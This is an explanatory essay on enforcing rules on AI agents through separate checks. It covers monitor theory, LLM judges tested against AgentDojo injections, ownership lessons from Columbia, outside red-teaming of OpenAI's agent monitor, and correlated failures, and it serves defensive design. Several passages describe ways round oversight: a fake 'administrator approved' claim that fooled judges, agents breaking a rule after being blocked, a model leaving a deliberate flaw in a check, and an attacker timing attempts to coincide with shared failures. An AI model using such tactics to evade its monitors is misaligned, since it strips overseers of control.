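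- The backup is in another system, so the storage service cannot check it in the same step. Before issuing the permission, the decision point asks the backup store for a hold, a promise not to delete the copy for a set time. If the permission lasts 30 seconds, a deletion takes up to 20 and the clocks may differ by one, the hold must last at least 51 seconds.

After the deletion, the backup is the only copy left, so erasing it requires a human signature. The main drawback is that busy volumes are harder to delete. If programs write to a volume every second, its version number will rarely match, so the company has to stop the writes before it can delete anything.

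Limits on totals have a similar gap. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 daily limit has spent $4,700 and submits two $200 purchases at the same moment. If the decision point checks each against the recorded total before either goes through, it approves both, and the agent spends $5,100. The decision point should reserve the money as it approves each purchase and release it if the purchase fails.

Anthropic describes this kind of problem with symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If a check confirms that a link is inside a permitted folder and only then follows it, the agent can reach a file outside the folder. The check should follow the link first and test whether the real location is permitted. It should then give the agent the opened file, because otherwise the agent could change the link after the check.

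Tool approvals can also go out of date. A user can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the provider of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. The approval is tied to the tool's name, not to what it does. Anthropic continuously reviews the tools in its own directory and advises trying any others on fake data first.

### What watching and stopping can enforce

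Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, not what the program will do next or might have done instead. He concluded that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Every violation of a safety property can be detected after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

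In symbols, let Γ be the set of permitted executions, where an execution is the whole sequence of a program's steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every execution *σ* outside Γ,

there is a step *i* such that *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ Γ for every continuation *τ*.

Here *σ*[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of *σ*. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every message in the second. It has to recognise every way the program could send something, so the rule depends on how well it defines sending.

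Two common kinds of rule are not safety properties. If a rule says that a paying customer must eventually receive the service, no finite record of events can show a violation, because the service might still arrive later. A rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret cannot be judged from one execution, because the answer depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading the secret, but it will then block harmless messages too.

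A rule must be a safety property for the check to enforce it, but not every safety property is enforceable. For example, if a rule says nobody may have to wait more than ten minutes for a resource, a violation is visible after ten minutes, but stopping the program doesn't prevent it because time keeps passing. The server company's stop rule avoids this problem because it forbids activity after a deadline, so cutting the agent off satisfies it. Cutting the agent off could not enforce a rule that it must finish its maintenance within an hour.

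Stopping the whole program is also more drastic than necessary. The server company's proxy refuses one command and lets the agent try something else. Schneider found that letting a monitor respond this way does not change which rules it can enforce.

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor can hold back the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both, so no money moves if the confirmation never comes.

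*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that this advantage disappears when a monitor must decide immediately on an irreversible action. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Holding actions back, as KAIROS does with file changes, restores some of the advantage, but only when the agent can continue without the real result. An agent that needs the bank's receipt to write its confirmation would wait forever.

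Ray proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly, stopping every violation and no permitted action, only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor's memory holds enough information to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. The proof assumes that the facts the monitor looks up are correct. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, because the monitor can keep one running total per recipient and day. But the monitor needs a trusted clock to determine when a new day begins.

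Richer rule languages make the rules harder to check. Ray shows that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether the set would ever block anything. In a more limited language, where counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed number, a program can always determine this, though it may be slow. Spending limits and bans after revoked access can be written in the limited language, so the server company has little reason to use the richer one.

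### Rules that need a judgment

Some rules depend on a question that no program answers reliably, such as whether an email contains personal data. A company can use a language model as the judge, but it will miss some violations and block some permitted actions. Making the judge stricter reduces the misses but blocks more permitted actions. Ray shows that, for a fixed set of information, there is a limit to how good this trade-off can be, and extra software around the judge cannot raise it. Only better information can raise the limit, such as an independent record of who wrote an instruction.

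Small error rates add up over a long task. If a judge misses a fraction *β* of violations and an agent makes *H* forbidden attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*

assuming that the misses are independent. With *β* at 1% and 50 attempts, this is about 40%. A signature check has no comparable error rate, so the server company should base its rules on signatures and counts where it can.

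Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attacks. Ray calibrated each judge's strictness on half the examples to meet a target for missed attacks. With a target of 10%, the Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, which is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. The calibration adds one miss to the count, so even a judge that caught all 18 attacks in its half would count as missing one in 19, or 5.3%.

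Judges can also be misled by the text they read. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, without changing the action itself. At a fixed level of strictness, 8 of the 11 judges in this test missed significantly more attacks, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. The claim is another self-reported fact, and a decision point that verified a signature would have ignored it.

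In another experiment, a small local model ran 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a judge. The stricter of two judges cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. When Ray reran 389 of the tasks in pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this judge and 5 succeeded only with it. A refusal changes what the agent does next, and sometimes the next attempt is worse. In Abdullah X's study, eight agents broke the rule after the local guard had blocked them. Operators need to test a judge with the agent running, because recorded transcripts can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal.

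### Six rules for the server company

The table sorts six rules that the company might want. "Partly" means that the check prevents many violations but not all.

| Rule | Can a separate check enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No irreversible deletion without a signed approval | Yes | The check can verify the signature and inspect the backups itself |
| No more than $5,000 of purchases a day | Yes | The check needs a running total, reservations and its own clock |
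| No activity more than 60 seconds after a stop order | Partly | The check can refuse new commands, but a ten-minute copy that has already begun may run on |
| No personal data in emails to people outside an approved list | Partly | The check can verify the list, but a judge has to recognise personal data |
| Reports reveal nothing about customers' confidential prices | No | The answer depends on what the reports would have said if the prices had been different |
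| Every database move eventually finishes | No | An unfinished move might still finish later, and stopping the agent does not complete it |

The first two answers hold only if every deletion and purchase passes through the enforcement point.

The company can replace the last two rules with ones that a check can enforce. It can bar an agent that has read the price list from writing any report for outsiders, and give that work to an agent without access to the prices. For database moves, it can forbid deleting the original until the check has compared it with the new copy.

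## Who should own the check?

A check that gathers its own facts, holds its own keys and runs on its own machines can still fail if somebody entitled to change it weakens it. At the server company, an engineer could extend the life of an approval from 24 hours to 30 days, so that a signature given for one job still works for the next. A manager could exempt a group of volumes until a project ends. The finance department could cut the check's reserve from three machines to one. All of them would be using their own accounts, and the log would show only authorised changes.

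The pressure often comes from a manager who is responsible for meeting a delivery date. That manager sees the rule delay work every week but doesn't see the losses it prevents. California has accused OpenAI of giving in to this kind of pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, whose lawsuit alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety.

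### One exemption request, two owners

Suppose the company must clear an old storage system by Monday, when the rental contract ends. On Friday afternoon, 400 volumes remain. The decision point has blocked several deletions, and the migration manager concludes that the rule will delay the whole job.

If the manager also owns the check, the manager takes ten minutes to add a rule exempting every volume on the old system, and the agent finishes on Saturday. Nobody has looked at which volumes lacked a second copy. The exemption also stays in place after the migration ends, because removing it is nobody's job. Six months later, the company gives a new system the old one's name, and the exemption applies to the new system too.

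If a security team under a different executive owns the check, the manager has to ask that team for an exemption. An engineer compares the list of volumes with the backup store and finds that 385 of them have a tested copy. Those deletions are reversible and never needed an exemption. The engineer copies 14 of the other volumes to cheap storage overnight. The last one is too large to copy by Monday, and no authorised person will sign for it, so the security team refuses to exempt it and the company pays for another month's rental.

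The manager may have been right that the last volume was worthless, and if so, the company wasted the rent on it. But because the check had a separate owner, someone who gained nothing from meeting the deadline examined the request, and it shrank from 400 volumes to one.

### What an owner needs to control

Ownership of a check covers six things. If the agent's team keeps any of them, it can weaken the check without touching the rest.

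| Part of ownership | What the agent's team could do with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Change how the check decides whether a deletion is irreversible |
| Rules | Add exemptions or raise limits while the code stays the same |
| Deployment rights | Reinstall an old version, or delay a stricter one |
| Budget | Shrink the reserved capacity, or leave the check's engineering posts empty |
| On-call duty | Answer a 3 am alert by switching the check off, because that gets the agent working soonest |
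| Authority to refuse | Overrule every objection, so that the nominal owner only gives advice |

A company can easily overlook the budget when it moves a check to another team, because the money often stays with the project that uses the check. On-call duty is probably the most expensive part to move, since the new owner needs enough engineers to answer alerts at any hour.

### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

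NASA's safety staff lacked several of these powers when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. It also bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the reviewers' jobs depended on the programme they reviewed. One division chief held four roles across a centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

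The programme listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a component, so many of the waivers may have been unavoidable. But NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of them for ten years.

During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for images of the possible damage. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. The accident investigation board thought this reversed the burden of proof, because operators should have to show that a flight is safe. The safety staff in the relevant meetings were largely silent.

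After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety work across the agency still depended on money from the programmes and centres. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had not centralised the funding 13 years later.

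The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each launch was ready, and be the only body able to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, whom Warwick quotes.

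In 2004, NASA reported that its new Engineering and Safety Center was providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. This addressed one weakness the Board had found, which was that safety staff could not do detailed analyses of their own. The Board had separately recommended a power to refuse waivers, which a testing centre does not provide.

The Columbia accident is strong evidence that paying reviewers from the budget of the programme they review can silence them, but weaker evidence that independent review would have saved the crew. Foam strikes had come to seem routine over 22 years, and an independent office might have accepted them too. The Board also reported that 2.9% of launches independently verified by the Aerospace Corporation for the US Air Force failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so independent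 review may not explain the whole gap.

### Two approvals for a weaker rule

The US Navy began its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in 1963 after the loss of the submarine Thresher. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from two other organisations, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. In 2002, a task force suggested something similar for the space shuttle, with an independent safety body holding one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch. The Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch.

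At the server company, both the agent's team and the check's owner should have to approve any relaxation of an invariant. The agent's team should not decide alone because it gains from meeting the deadline. The check's owner has less to gain but may not know the consequences. For example, the security team might exempt "scratch" volumes to reduce its own workload, unaware that the billing software stores unpaid invoices on them.

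If each team would approve 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get both approvals. Requiring both approvals also blocks more harmless requests. If each team wrongly refuses 5% of them, the two together refuse almost 10%. Their mistakes won't be independent if both teams rely on the same summary from the person who wants the exemption, or if both report to the same executive.

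The control plane should enforce this by accepting a weaker rule only if both teams sign it, each with a key the other does not have. Each relaxation should also expire on a set date, when the old rule returns unless both teams sign again. An expiry date would have removed the migration manager's forgotten exemption. The check's owner could be allowed to tighten a rule alone, since waiting for a second approval leaves a known gap open. The stricter rule still needs a staged release.

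### The costs of a separate owner

Separate ownership makes every change slower, so the rules can fall behind the system they cover. Suppose the agent's team adopts storage that keeps automatic snapshots, from which anyone can restore a deleted volume. If the check's rules do not account for snapshots, it requires a signature for each deletion. Approvers then receive dozens of needless requests a day and stop reading them. A delay can also leave a gap in the check, for instance if the new storage has a command that empties volumes and the old rules do not cover that command.

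A separate owner may also understand too little to judge a request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had this problem as well as a lack of independence. System safety specialists worked apart from mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. Safety staff could either accept the programme's analyses or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The Board also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity, which can itself cause failures.

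The Board proposed giving engineering responsibility to independent people, with the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme as a model. The Navy makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety instead of leaving it to a separate oversight office. Key headquarters staff regularly rotate into field posts, and the director serves for at least eight years.

The server company could lend engineers from the agent's team to the check's owner for six months at a time, provided they do not rule on their old team's requests. The agent's team could also draft changes to the rules and tests for the owner to review and install. Giving the owner a deadline of, say, two working days would limit the delay, and no answer by then would count as a refusal.

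These arrangements are too expensive to use for every rule. The company needs a separate owner for the deletion and stop rules, because breaking them can cause permanent harm, but the agent's own team can own a limit on status reports. A firm with ten employees may not have two managers who are independent of each other, so it could give the second signature to a non-executive director or an outside contractor.

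### When the model writes the check

A separate team may still ask an AI model to write the check's code, so a model could help write the check that constrains it or its successors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure covers all of the company's code and does not show how much of any safety check Claude wrote. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

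Checks can also use models as judges. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI built its monitor for coding agents on its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people.

The more likely danger is that the check's author and its tester make the same honest mistake. If a model wrongly treats a snapshot on the same disk as a backup, it may write that mistake into both the code and the tests, and every test will pass. A model could also leave a weakness on purpose. It would not need access to the running check, because the company's own pipeline would deploy the flawed code.

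| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rule and its tests, and the model writes only the code | Code that misreads the rule | Faults that no test covers |
| An engineer outside the agent's team reads every line | Many errors, if the check is small | A deliberate flaw that looks like ordinary code |
| Another developer's model reviews the code | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models learned from similar training data |
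| Engineers prove that the code follows a rule written by people | Every violation within the proof's assumptions | A false assumption, or a rule that people stated wrongly |
| Engineers plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find | Careless or ineffective review | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

A second reviewer adds less than it seems to if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared misunderstanding, a little over 5% of faults get past both.

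People who review AI systems also depend on AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

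The most dependable safeguard is to keep the critical part small enough for people to write and read themselves. The server company can do this for the deletion rule, because the storage service's test of a signed permission has only five conditions. The company also has to control the tools that build the check, because a compiler can insert a flaw that isn't in the source code, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984. This safeguard doesn't work for a check that judges the meaning of text, because the check's behaviour comes mostly from a model that nobody can read line by line.

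### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

Two teams in one company usually answer to the same chief executive, who can order both to sign off. An outside reviewer is harder to overrule but depends on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research tried outside review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. The two reviewers wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

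The two reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation, and the monitor's prompts and configuration. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals.

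The publication terms were much tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what it had removed, though they expected later evaluations to be more transparent. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a report they can see only in part.

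*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that reviewers estimated 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. This traffic came through the internal Responses API from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. The estimate was substantially uncertain in both directions. For OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the eligible share was 99.2%. The figures describe the monitoring system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

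The reviewers also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR has not evaluated this claim.

A similar three-week review at Anthropic had also found new vulnerabilities. The company had patched some of them by March, when METR (2026) described the exercise. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Both reviews suggest that outsiders with deep access can find faults that a company's own staff have missed.

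OpenAI agreed to longer reviews in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

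Critics object that OpenAI still controls too much of the assessors' access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a review is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the reviewers examine.

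In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also reproduces Apollo's publication terms, which improve on those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

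Even with full access, a reviewer who can only report findings has less power than an owner who can refuse a change. METR and Redwood delivered their findings, but fixing the faults was up to OpenAI. The server company could give an outside firm the power to refuse by making it one of the two signatories needed to relax the deletion rule. The firm would need engineers who understand the storage system and are available outside working hours, and a contract that the company cannot cancel right after a refusal.

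## How much protection does separation add, and how can it be tested?

Separate machines, credentials, capacity and owners cost money, and the server company could spend that money on better code for its check. Which choice prevents more harm depends on how the check usually fails.

Take an invented case in which the agent makes 100 forbidden attempts a year. Five of them coincide with a shared failure that has removed the check, such as an overload of machines that the agent also uses. Of the other attempts, the check misses 1% through its own faults. If *N* is the number of attempts, *s* the fraction that coincide with a shared failure and *m* the fraction that a working check misses, the expected number of breaches is

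*B* = *N* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

| Improvement | *s* | *m* | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 5.95 |
| The check misses ten times fewer attempts | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1 |
| Shared failures become ten times rarer | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6 |

Even a perfect check would not stop the five attempts made while it was absent. But *s* and *m* are interchangeable in the formula, so the advice reverses when the check's own errors cause most of the breaches. If a language model judges the agent's emails and misses 20% of violations, the total is 24 breaches. Making shared failures ten times rarer lowers the total to 20.4, while halving the model's misses lowers it to 14.5.

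The company can estimate *m* by testing the check, but *s* is harder to estimate, and the check's uptime is a poor substitute. If a runaway agent overloads the servers, the check's few hours of downtime a year may be when the agent makes its forbidden attempts.

### The beta-factor model

Process engineers quantify shared failures between redundant channels with the beta-factor model, which is included in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Each channel is a piece of equipment that can shut a process down alone. The server company would have two channels if it could stop its agent either by revoking access to the model or by cutting the network connection.

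The model gives the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection does not work when somebody needs it. It uses three quantities:

- *λ* is the rate at which a channel suffers dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests it.
- *T* is the time between tests.
- *β* is the fraction of those failures that disable both channels at once.

If a channel passed its last test *t* hours ago, the probability that it has failed since then is about *λt*, as long as this number is small. Averaging over the whole interval between tests gives *λT*/2. For two channels that fail independently, the probability that both have failed is (*λt*)², and its average is (*λT*)²/3. When some failures are shared, only the fraction 1 − *β* of each channel's failures is independent, and the rest act like the failures of a single channel. The result is

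probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2

With one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year, or 8,760 hours, *λT* is 0.00876.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00438 | |
| Two channels, *β* = 0 | 0.000026 | About 170 times |
| Two channels, *β* = 0.1 | 0.00046 | About 10 times |

At *β* = 0.1, shared failures account for about 95% of the remaining risk. A third channel with the same weaknesses would add almost no protection, but halving *β* would nearly halve the risk. More frequent tests also help if they reveal shared failures. Testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the last figure to about 0.000037.

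The formula omits repair time and failures that coincide with the demand. For example, a runaway agent that needs to be stopped may overload the stop service. The formula also assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, which describes ageing parts better than software, where the same input can trigger the same bug every time. IEC 61508 handles design errors mainly through rules about how engineers work.

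The value of *β* is also uncertain. Shared failures are usually too rare to count at a single site, so engineers often estimate *β* from a checklist about separation, diversity and maintenance. The checklist is meant for industrial equipment, so a *β* of 10% for two ways of stopping an AI agent would be a guess.

### Separately written programs

An obvious way to reduce *β* is to have different people build the two channels. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

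Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. That was far more than independent failures would have produced, so they rejected the assumption of independence. Programmers who worked separately still made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

A second version may still be useful, because two programs that sometimes fail together may do so much less often than either fails alone. The programmers in the experiment were students solving a single problem, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. But a company that hires two teams to write two checks cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

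### Correlated errors between AI agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a finding that two AI agents were wrong together 3.53 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The figure comes from *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), where the agents were two conventional classifiers, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, rather than language models. They sorted 82,332 records of network traffic by severity.

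One classifier was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the other in 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%, or 3.53 times as often. The classifiers used different methods but were trained on the same data and used the same 30 features of each record. On a set of hospital records, the increase was only 1.30-fold, so the 3.53-fold increase does not apply generally.

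The study shows a risk in designs that call a person only when two checks disagree. In 1,793 cases, the combined system rated a record as less serious than it was, and the two classifiers agreed in 90.6% of these. That share is high partly because the system resolved each disagreement by using the more severe rating, which removed most of the errors where the classifiers disagreed. Still, a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed 1,625 dangerous errors.

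McDonnell and colleagues also replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with one of a different type. This reduced the correlation between errors on the network data but increased it on the hospital data. They therefore recommend measuring how the errors of two candidate classifiers coincide before building a system on the pair.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had two language-model agents work in sequence on 6,000 retail and finance tasks and used ordinary programs to score the results. When both agents used the model Mistral Small 24B, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0%.

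That overlap was 79.4% with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the second agent. So changing the model helped somewhat, but a model from a different vendor was not reliably better than a different model from the same vendor.

The second agent may have inherited some of the failures, because the first agent passed its work to it. But the same pattern appeared when agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. Some tasks are also hard for any model, which alone makes failures coincide. The models were small and neither agent was checking the other, so the experiment does not measure how often a monitor misses violations by a copy of itself.

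If two checks each miss 1% of violations, the share that gets past both can be anywhere from 0% to 1%. It is 0.01% only if the misses are independent. A company can narrow the range by running both checks on the same test violations and counting how many get past both.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used joint measurements of this kind for groups of four agents. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. Using ten statistics on how often the agents succeeded alone and together, the researchers could guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 24.6%. Four more statistics raised the guarantee to 41.2%, which is still below the observed rate because the guarantee has to hold for every pattern of failures that fits the measurements.

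### What an adversary does to the numbers

All these calculations assume that attempts and failures coincide by chance, but an adversary can choose when to make an attempt. In the invented case, 5% of attempts coincided with a shared failure. An attacker who can cause that failure, for instance by flooding a machine that both systems use, can make it coincide with every attempt, which raises the expected number of breaches from about six to 100.

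Two checks may share an error that affects only one input in a million. Random inputs would rarely trigger it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

Making shared weaknesses rarer slows an attacker down. If each try has a 5% chance of finding one, an attacker has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 tries. At 0.5% per try, reaching the same chance takes about 1,000 tries. That difference matters little for an agent that sends thousands of requests an hour, unless somebody reacts to its refused attempts. If the company suspends the agent after ten tries, its chance of success is about 40% in the first case and 5% in the second. An attacker who has read the check's documentation will do better than these figures, because the tries will not be random.

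Against an adversary, the company should therefore find out whether any route to a shared failure exists, and remove it where possible. It cannot learn this from an estimate of how often the failure occurs by accident.

### Finding hidden dependencies

A dependency map records everything the check needs to work. The company can build one with the kind of repeated search it used for credentials. The company starts with the proxy, the decision point and the stop service, adds whatever each needs, and does the same for each addition until it finds nothing new. It then compares the map with everything the agent can alter, exhaust or administer.

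Some shared dependencies, such as a power supply, are fairly harmless because a power cut stops both the check and the agent. A shared name service is more dangerous because, if it fails, the agent may keep working with stored addresses while a stop order cannot reach it. For each shared dependency, the company should work out whether the agent could continue without it while the check could not.

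Downdetector, which reports outages of other online services, had such a dependency. Its owner, Ookla, ran it in several regions and with several cloud providers so that it could report the failure of any one of them. But it went down during Cloudflare's November 2025 outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies* explains that Downdetector relied on Cloudflare for DNS, page delivery and bot protection. Ookla's engineers presumably knew this, but a diagram of the site's cloud providers alone would not have shown it.

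Removing the dependency would be expensive. Cloudflare reduces Downdetector's bandwidth costs and absorbs the surges of visitors that tend to come when other services fail. The site is free to use, so paying for a replacement would bring in no extra revenue. Dhruv Arora, Ookla's senior director of engineering, said building redundancy for these functions would involve "enormous overhead" and that his team numbers only in the double digits.

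A stop service can avoid most of that cost because a stop order is just a short message from one of a few known people. The service doesn't need fast page delivery or room for a million visitors. The server company could keep its ordinary approval pages behind a provider such as Cloudflare and build a simple second route for stop orders. That route should also bypass the provider's bot protection, because during the outage Cloudflare's protection began to block legitimate visitors and Downdetector's team had to turn it off temporarily.

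A single change can also make a map wrong. On 21 April 2020, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, changed the rules of its monitoring system. This created a circular dependency in Thanos, a component that combines measurements from many monitoring servers, and queries slowed down and then timed out. GitLab's incident review *2020-04-22 Lack of Observability* (2020) records that no alert went out and that staff noticed the problem only because their dashboards stopped loading. The disruption lasted about 10 hours but did not affect customers.

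A colleague had reviewed the change and missed the loop. Afterwards, GitLab planned alerts from outside the monitoring system. The server company should do the same for its check. A program should also rebuild the dependency map from the live configuration before each change takes effect.

### Causing failures on purpose

A dependency map contains only the dependencies that somebody has found. Fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose and recording its effects, can reveal others. The server company could delay the decision point's answers, fill the disk that holds its log, let a test certificate expire or block the name service. Before each test, the engineers write down what they expect to happen. If blocking the name service unexpectedly stops the approval device from working, the map is missing a dependency.

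The engineers should test a copy of the system first, then a small part of the real one, because a copy can be too small to reveal a fault. OpenAI found this in December 2024, when its telemetry service overloaded only large clusters. Combinations of faults also matter, but there are too many to test them all, since even twenty components form 190 pairs. The engineers should start with pairs that one event could disable together.

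To measure the miss rate *m*, the company can plant violations by creating decoy volumes that have no backup and sending requests to delete them without approval. If the check refuses all *n* requests, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. It needs about 300 refusals without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The claim covers only violations that resemble the decoys. Testers should send the requests by every route the agent can use, including scripts and other services, because requests sent directly to the check would not reveal a route that bypasses it.

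Planted violations show whether the check gives correct verdicts, but not whether the agent could tamper with it. To test that, the company gives a few engineers the agent's login and command line and asks them to alter, stop, overload, impersonate or bypass the check. An administrator's test account is unsuitable because its rights differ from the agent's. Every attempt should fail and raise an alert. People from outside the company may try routes that its own staff overlook, as the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI suggests. A week without a successful attack is only moderate evidence, because a real attacker may have more time or skill.

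### Timed stop drills

Homeland Security News Wire uses the term "stand-down drill" for a test in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost its access and is doing nothing. The organisation should run the drill while agents are working as a team, because a drill with one agent would not reveal, for example, that a second agent picks up the stopped agent's unfinished tasks.

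Such drills seem uncommon. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from an alarming result.

The server company should measure the time from when somebody decides to stop the agent to the agent's last effect on any other system. It should use the storage service and network logs to find when that last effect happened, because the agent's framework may report a run as cancelled before its effects have ended.

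The company can compare the result with its calculated worst case, which was 51 seconds in the earlier example. If a drill takes 70 seconds, one of the assumptions is wrong. A 20-second result is only weak evidence that the assumptions are right, because the lease may have been about to expire when the order was given. The engineers should give the order at different moments, including in the middle of a long copy and during an overload, and record the longest time.

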